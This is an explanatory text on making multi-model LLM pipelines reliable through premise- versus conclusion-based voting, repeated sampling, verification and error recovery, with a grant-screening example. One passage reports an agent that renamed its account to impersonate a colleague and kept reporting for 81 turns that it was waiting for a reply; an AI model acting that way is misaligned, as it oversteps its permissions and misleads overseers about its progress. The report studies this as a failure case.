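The defendant is liable if the judges vote on the premises, but not if they vote on the conclusion. Each judge's answers are consistent, but the three majority answers contradict one another. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager wrote about such cases in 1986, and Kornhauser later named the problem the *doctrinal paradox*. Philosophers also call it the *discursive dilemma*, because it can affect any group that has to give reasons for its decisions.

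Conclusion-based voting is the stricter method, because the two methods can disagree only when premise-based voting gives "yes" and conclusion-based voting gives "no". If most models answer "yes" to the conclusion, those models also answer "yes" to every premise, so premise-based voting gives "yes" as well.

### Which method is right more often

Suppose three models each answer two premises, each answer has a 70% chance of being right, and all the errors are independent. If both premises are true, the majority is right on one premise when all three models are right or exactly two are:

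0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Premise-based voting needs this to happen for both premises, which has a probability of 0.784² = 0.615.

In conclusion-based voting, a model votes "yes" only if it accepts both premises, which has a probability of 0.7² = 0.49. The chance that at least two of the three do so is:

0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 = 0.118 + 0.367 = 0.485

The same method gives the other cases.

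| Premises that are true | Premise-based voting is right | Conclusion-based voting is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61% | 49% |
| One | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

When a premise is false, the right verdict is "no", and conclusion-based voting, the stricter method, does better. Which method is more accurate overall depends on how often the premises are true. If each is independently true half of the time, premise-based voting is right in 80.7% of cases and conclusion-based voting in 80.9%. Premise-based voting becomes more accurate once each premise is true more than about 51% of the time.

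The result is this close because, with three models, the two methods disagree only when the votes follow the pattern in the contract case, with two votes to one for each premise. If a premise had a 50% chance of being true beforehand, two votes to one from such models raise that chance to 70%. The probability that both premises are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely to be correct. Premise-based voting treats both 70% premises as settled and joins them, which is the same step that produces the contradiction in the lottery paradox.

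### What happens as the panel grows

*Condorcet's jury theorem* (1785) concerns a vote on a single yes-or-no question. If voters err independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then the majority vote of an odd-numbered group of three or more is right more often than a single voter. Its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 92% with eleven. If each voter's probability of being right is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

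Premise-based voting benefits from the theorem on every premise, but conclusion-based voting may not benefit from it. A model that is right on each premise 70% of the time accepts a true conjunction of two premises only 49% of the time, which is less than half. The table gives the share of true conjunctions that each method accepts.

| Models, each right 70% of the time | Premise-based voting | Conclusion-based voting |
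|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 61% | 49% |
| 11 | 85% | 47% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 42% |

With two premises, each model accepts a true conjunction more than half of the time if its accuracy on each premise is above √0.5, or 70.7%. Above that threshold, adding enough models makes either voting method reliable. When at least one premise is false, the accuracy of both methods approaches 100% as models are added, as long as the models do better than chance on each premise.

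In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2002), List calculates how often the votes contradict one another as in the contract case. If each voter is equally likely to accept both premises, only the first, only the second or neither, this contradiction occurs 9.4% of the time with three voters and 22% with eleven, and the rate approaches 25% for large groups. A revised version of the paper appeared in 2005 as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*.

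Small changes in opinion can greatly change how often the paradox occurs. Suppose each voter has a 30% chance of accepting both premises, a 20% chance of accepting neither, a 25% chance of accepting only the first and a 25% chance of accepting only the second. The paradox then occurs in 11% of votes with three people, 71% with 101 and over 99% with 1,001. In a large group, the shares of votes will be close to these probabilities, so about 55% will accept each premise but only about 30% will accept both. If each voter instead has a 55% chance of accepting both premises, the paradox almost disappears in large groups.

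List finds the same turning point of 70.7% for voters who are right more often than chance. If both premises are true and accuracy on each is between 50% and 70.7%, the paradox becomes almost certain as the group grows. The three 70% models in the example produce the paradox 13% of the time when both premises are true, 6% when one is true and 2% when neither is.

### Right for the right reasons

An "ineligible" verdict can be right even when some subanswers are wrong, but the applicant may then receive a false explanation. A stricter standard requires the verdict to be right for the right reasons, with every subanswer correct.

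In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) find that premise-based voting is always better at reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons, but that conclusion-based voting is sometimes more reliable at reaching the right conclusion regardless of the reasons.

Bovens and Rabinowicz give a brief proof in *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of the paper. They count a conclusion-based verdict as right for the right reasons if a majority of voters are right on both premises. That same majority is then right on each premise separately, so premise-based voting succeeds too. But premise-based voting can also succeed when the majority that is right on the first premise and the majority that is right on the second are not made up of exactly the same people.

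The three 70% models are right for the right reasons 61% of the time with premise-based voting and 49% of the time with conclusion-based voting, whichever premises are true. When exactly one premise is true, conclusion-based voting gives the right verdict in 89 of 100 cases on average, but in 40 of those 89, most of the models misjudged at least one premise.

Conclusion-based voting does better on the looser standard when there are few voters, when they are not very accurate, and when the premises are seldom true. Each of these makes it more likely that the group reaches the truth by mistake, which can happen only when the conjunction is false. Bovens and Rabinowicz add that someone who cares only about a method's reliability may not mind reaching the truth this way. A grants officer probably should mind, because under conclusion-based voting an application can fail without a majority against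 any of the conditions, which leaves the officer with no agreed reason to give the applicant.

Premise-based voting also has a weakness, because its result can depend on what counts as a premise. Suppose an applicant must be on either the English or the Scottish charity register. One model finds an English registration, another finds a Scottish one, and a third finds neither. If the models vote on each register separately, a majority votes "no" on each, so the applicant fails. If they vote on whether the applicant is a registered charity, the result is two to one for "yes".

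Numerical answers raise the same problem. In an example from Dietrich and List (2026), *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP, which is the product of the first two. Multiplying the median estimates of the first two gives €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Dietrich and List think premise-based methods are plausible when it is clear which quantities are basic and which follow from them. This may not be clear in a system like the economy or the climate. For the grant, the foundation's rules settle which questions are basic, provided the developer puts the five conditions to the vote as they are written.

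### Which error costs more

*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) compares the methods by their false negative rate, the chance of rejecting a true conjunction, and their false positive rate, the chance of accepting a false one. The paper calculates the false positive rate for the hardest case, in which exactly one of the two premises is false. If both rates count equally, premise-based voting is better for every odd number of voters from three up and every accuracy between 50% and 100%.

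The near tie for three models when each premise is true half of the time is consistent with this. In that example, exactly one premise is true in half of the cases and both are true in only a quarter, so false positives have twice as many chances to occur. A weight on false positives therefore has to reflect both how harmful they are and how often exactly one premise is true.

With three voters, conclusion-based voting is better when false positives' share of the total weight given to errors exceeds the voters' accuracy. If voters are right 70% of the time, false positives must count more than 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as false negatives. With eleven such voters, this threshold rises to about 6.6 times, based on the error rates that Alabert and Farré report. In the eleven-voter case, premise-based voting accepts 85% of true conjunctions and 7.2% of those with one false premise, while conclusion-based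 voting accepts 47% and 1.5%.

They also propose a compromise called *path-by-path* voting, which gives "yes" if the voters who accept both premises outnumber those who reject the first and also those who reject the second. With the same eleven voters, it accepts 61% of true conjunctions and 2.1% of those with one false premise. With three or five voters, it always gives the same result as conclusion-based voting.

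### More than two premises

The gap between the methods widens as premises are added. The table is calculated for three models that are each right 90% of the time on each premise, with independent errors.

| Premises | Accepts when all are true: one model | Conclusion-based | Premise-based | Accepts when one is false: conclusion-based | Premise-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 91% | 94% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
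| 5 | 59% | 63% | 87% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 28% | 75% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

With five premises, conclusion-based voting hardly improves on a single model at recognising eligible applicants, and with ten it does worse. A large panel helps only if each model's accuracy on each premise is above 70.7% with two premises, 87.1% with five and 93.3% with ten.

Suppose applications that meet all five grant conditions are as common as those that fail exactly one, and ignore those that fail more. Conclusion-based voting is then better only if a wrong acceptance is more than about 18 times as bad as a wrong rejection. This threshold is 9 times for two conditions and 27 times for ten. Later peer review can catch a wrong acceptance but not a wrong rejection, so premise-based voting looks like the better choice for grants.

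A developer who knows how accurate the models are can do better than either vote by calculating the probability that the verdict is correct. If each of the five premises had a 50% chance of being true beforehand and wins by two votes to one, each is 90% likely to be true and the verdict is 59% likely to be correct. If every vote is unanimous, the verdict is 99.3% likely to be correct. Premise-based voting gives "eligible" in both cases. With the probabilities, the developer can set a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is.

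### If the errors are correlated

The models may make the same mistakes. If three models always give identical answers, a vote among them is no more accurate than one model's answer. With 70% accuracy on each premise, both methods then accept a true conjunction of two premises 49% of the time, so premise-based voting loses its advantage. Repeated samples from one model can be nearly this similar.

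Dietrich and List think it is unrealistic to assume that voters err independently, because voters often share evidence or talk to one another. In their version of the jury theorem, errors are independent only when these shared influences are held fixed, and the evidence sometimes misleads all the voters. As long as misleading situations are no more likely than equally helpful ones, larger groups are at least as accurate as smaller ones on each question, but accuracy usually levels off below 100% as groups grow.

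Suppose a document is scanned so badly that every model has to guess on both premises. Premise-based voting accepts the application a quarter of the time, however many models vote. Conclusion-based voting accepts it 16% of the time with three models and almost never with a large panel, even if the applicant is eligible.

Errors can also be correlated across premises, so that a model that is right on one premise is more likely to be right on the other. If each model is always right on both or wrong on both, the same models form the majority on each premise, and the two methods always agree. With two true premises and three models that are each right 70% of the time on each premise, both methods are then right 78% of the time. That is a much larger gain for conclusion-based voting, which is right 49% of the time when errors are independent across premises, than for premise-based voting, which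 is right 61% of the time.

Alabert and Farré's calculation of the effect for two premises requires three figures for each voter: accuracy on the first premise, accuracy on the second when the first answer is right, and accuracy on the second when the first answer is wrong. The last two can differ when one answer limits the other. In their example, a contract case, a judge who finds no contract must also answer that nobody broke it, a restriction that doesn't apply in the table of three judges. The three figures don't cover correlation between voters, which requires the joint probabilities of all their answers. It is easier to store every model's answer to every premise, apply both methods to applications that staff have checked, and count each method's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

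## Raising the reliability of a long chain by repetition and checking

A developer can also hold a vote at every step of a much longer chain. By the product rule, 100 independent steps that are each right 99% of the time have a 37% chance of all being right, and a million such steps have practically no chance. But the chain's reliability depends on the accuracy of the answer the pipeline finally accepts at each step, which can be far higher than the accuracy of a single call if the pipeline repeats the step or checks the result. In some tasks, the pipeline can also repair a mistake later. How much repeats and checks help depends mainly on whether they make the same mistakes as the first attempt.

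### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

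The new system, MAKER, uses separate model calls for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It leaves out the earlier history, so old material can't interfere with the answer. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. The program repeats the question until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes that answer to the next step. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and k = 3, MAKER completed every move without an error.

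### The voting formula

Suppose each call independently gives the right answer with probability p, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes, and that particular sequence of votes has a probability of pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with a probability of pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so the right answer wins with odds of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. For a chain of s steps:

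P(one step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

P(all steps right) = P(one step right)ˢ

Having only one wrong answer is the worst case, because wrong votes that are split among several answers are less likely to win. With calls that are right 99% of the time, the formula gives these results for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Lead required | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right | Average calls per step |
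|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the lead from three to four takes a third more calls and nearly triples the chance of success. Each vote added to the lead makes a wrong step 99 times rarer, so a chain 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger to be equally reliable. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on the order of once in 1,000 calls when its answers were short, so a lead of three was enough.

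This works only if the steps are small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, two calls would almost never agree on the whole sequence. The run would then cost about 23,000 times as much as with one move per call, according to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula.

### When every repeat makes the same mistake

Suppose each step also has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the same wrong answer in every sample. The chance that the run contains no such step is 0.999999¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁵, or 35%. The chance of success can't exceed that, whether the required lead is four votes or forty. A developer would be unlikely to notice the problem in advance, since a test of 10,000 random steps has only a 1% chance of including such a step.

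Meyerson and colleagues looked for shared errors by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step was wrong both times. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the full run. The count was much higher when the program accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones.

MAKER discarded any answer that broke the required format or reached 750 tokens, and sampled again. The error rate rose to about 10% once answers passed roughly 700 tokens, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. Discarding these answers hardly changed the average error rate, because they were rare, but it reduced the number of steps with two wrong votes.

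One step still needed 18 votes. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top one. Both answers gave the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so the program counted them as different answers. This split the wrong votes and probably helped the right answer win. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples, or using different models, to make such errors less likely to recur, but they did neither in this run.

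The puzzle is a favourable case. The prompt supplied a correct strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The steps were nearly uniform, each had one right answer, and a program could compare answers exactly. The researchers also knew every right answer in advance, so they could measure the error rate and choose the lead. In a smaller experiment, the model had to split up multiplication problems itself and also vote on how to split them. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Those problems also have exact answers, unlike much of what people use pipelines for.

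Nothing gets lost between steps in the puzzle either, because a short list describes the whole position. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model the general case, in which a fresh call avoids the distraction of a long history but may miss something the handover left out. When they tested the model on reconciling ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, handing over to a fresh agent every five transactions beat using a single agent, as they had predicted from their measurements of the two effects. If handovers reduce accuracy more than a long history does, splitting the work makes it less reliable.

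Their model also sets a minimum error for repeated sampling. In their main example, this minimum is the error rate multiplied by the correlation between samples. With a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.4, no number of samples brings the error below 2%.

*The Six Sigma Agent*, from the software company Lyzr, claims a much larger gain in reliability. Its main analysis assumes that different random seeds make errors independent. If they did, five calls that are each wrong 5% of the time would give a wrong majority only about 0.1% of the time. The system adds calls when the vote is close, up to 13, and is supposed to reach 3.4 errors per million actions. The paper reports a 14,700-fold improvement, which is 5% divided by 3.4 per million.

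If all the calls gave the same wrong answer on one action in 1,000, the system would make at least 1,000 errors per million, about 300 times its target. The system spreads its calls over different models, which should help, but the measured correlations between leading models are far from zero. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is no higher than 3.4 per million, a tester would need to check about 880,000 actions and find no errors.

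### Two measures of error amplification

Adding agents can also make a system worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs in 260 combinations of model, design and task. Its often-quoted figures for error amplification, 17.2 times for teams of independent agents and 4.4 times for teams with a central coordinator, do not measure how much more often a team's final answer is wrong.

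They are *trace-level* factors, which estimate from the tokens in the agents' logs how much extra work arises from failures of coordination. The *task-level* factor is simpler:

task-level factor = share of tasks the team fails / share of tasks a single agent fails

Kim, Gu and colleagues put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in their results give slightly lower figures.

| Design | Tasks completed | Task-level factor from these averages | Trace-level factor |
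|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Suppose a single agent fails 5% of the time. Multiplying by the trace-level factor of 17.2 would give a failure rate of 86% for a team of independent agents, while the task-level factor gives about 6%. In a regression on all 260 combinations, the trace-level factor had no significant effect by itself or in interaction with the number of tools. Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant only before correction for the number of tests.

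The system joined the independent agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so their poor result isn't evidence against majority voting. All the designs also had about the same total budget, which left each agent in a team with a smaller share.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. Agents with a central coordinator raised success on financial research from 34.9% to 63.1%, a task-level factor of 0.57. In that task, agents could look into regulation, company filings and operations separately. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the one before, independent agents cut success from 56.8% to 17.0%, a factor of 1.9. A developer should therefore measure the factor on the task in question.

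### When to send a vote to a verifier

Checking every answer is often too expensive, so a pipeline might send only some of its votes to a more reliable verifier. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, show with a mathematical model that sending the close votes, which seems the obvious choice, can be worse than choosing votes at random.

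In the model, nine agents vote on a yes-or-no question. In 90% of cases, each agent errs 20% of the time, independently of the others. In the other 10%, a shared failure such as a misleading document raises each agent's error rate to 80% or 90%. The verifier errs 2% of the time in every case, and its answer replaces the majority's. The table, calculated from these assumptions, shows how often the majority is wrong.

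| Vote | Majority wrong if agents err 80% of the time in a shared failure | Majority wrong if they err 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 26% | 21% |
| 6 to 3 | 11% | 4% |
| 7 to 2 | 10% | 6% |
| 8 to 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 9 to 0 | 10% | 24% |

With the more severe failure, a unanimous vote is more likely to be wrong than a 5-to-4 vote. Out of 10,000 cases, about 1,208 produce a unanimous right answer under ordinary conditions and 387 produce a unanimous wrong answer because of a shared failure, so 24% of the unanimous votes are wrong.

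The benefit of a check is the majority's error rate for that kind of vote minus the verifier's error rate. Krishnamaneni and Kurni compare three ways to use the same number of checks, which is enough to check every vote that splits 5 to 4 or 6 to 3.

| Error rate in a shared failure | No checks | Close votes checked | Random votes checked | Votes with the largest benefit checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
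| 80% | 11.6% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 11.8% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

To use the last method, a developer must know how often the majority and the verifier are wrong at each margin. They can estimate this by having staff check a sample of votes at every margin, including unanimous ones.

The verifier also has to be independent of the shared failure. If agents err 80% of the time in a shared failure and the verifier always errs in one, checking every case gives an error rate of 11.8%, compared with 11.6% without checks. In Anchan and Sen's model, a verifier that normally catches 90% of errors catches only 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 54% if it has a dependence of 0.4 on the model it checks. Both models rest on assumed error rates, so they show which quantities to measure in a real pipeline but not what their values are.

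### Recovering from a first mistake

In tasks that allow repair, a mistake does not always lead to failure. The simple recovery model of Wang and colleagues has three states: clean, containing an error, and permanently failed. As before, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error and, once there is an error, a 5% chance of permanent failure.

If the chance of recovery is 25% per step, an error ends in recovery with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05), or 83%, and lasts 3.3 steps on average. Calculating the probabilities step by step for 100 steps gives the last row of this table.

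| Chance of recovery per step | Clean after 100 steps | Clean or still running with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 11% |
| 5% | 23% | 31% |
| 25% | 58% | 64% |

Without recovery, the share of clean runs is 0.97¹⁰⁰, the product rule's figure. Recovery raises it twelvefold, although new errors arise just as often. The model sets no limit on the number of steps, but real agents often have one. In the household simulation that Lin and colleagues used, an agent that recovered from 60% of its setbacks still completed few of those tasks because it ran out of steps.

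The failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied suggest that agents can be poor at recovering from mistakes. The first mistake typically came 18% of the way through a run, so there was usually plenty of time to correct it. In 31% of the runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't show how often the model recovers.

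Wang and colleagues judge that returning to a saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, and that in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. One agent they describe needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory wouldn't have changed the account name back. Among other controls, they recommend an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents have ignored, and regular checks of the agent's beliefs against the outside world.

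### Where to spend a limited checking budget on grants

For the grant pipeline, repeating the model calls is the cheapest option. If each of the five "yes" answers is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent across premises, the verdict is right 86% of the time. Repeating each question until one answer leads by two votes raises this to 99.5% if the repeats are independent, with about twice as many calls. But if two of the three errors per hundred recur in every repeat, the verdict can't be right more than about 90% of the time. The developer can estimate how many errors recur by repeating the calls on files that staff have already checked and counting the errors that persist, which only a different source or a person can correct.

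Staff checked 100 "eligible" verdicts and found 20 wrong. Suppose an officer had time to check only 100 single conditions, and each check correctly showed whether the condition was met. Checking all five conditions on 20 random files would find four wrong verdicts on average. Checking only charity status on all 100 files would find ten, because that subanswer was wrong in ten of them.

The income subanswer was wrong just as often, but six of its ten errors were in files where the charity subanswer was also wrong. Once the officer has removed the files with charity errors, checking income in the remaining 90 finds only four more errors. The best second check is therefore the one that finds the most errors in the remaining files, which may not be the check on the subanswer with the highest overall error rate. If the errors share a visible cause, such as a bad scan, the officer should start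 with the affected files and get the facts from another source, such as the public register.

The officer should also check some rejections, since a wrongly rejected application may never reach an expert. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the charity call returned 140 "no" answers, of which 45 were wrong, and 860 "yes" answers, of which 5 were wrong. Checking the 140 would find nine times as many errors as checking the 860, with about a sixth of the work. The most useful rejections to check are those with a single "no", because correcting that one answer can reverse the verdict. The officer should reserve some checks for files chosen at random, including those on which every call agreed, because a mistake that all the calls share produces no disagreement.
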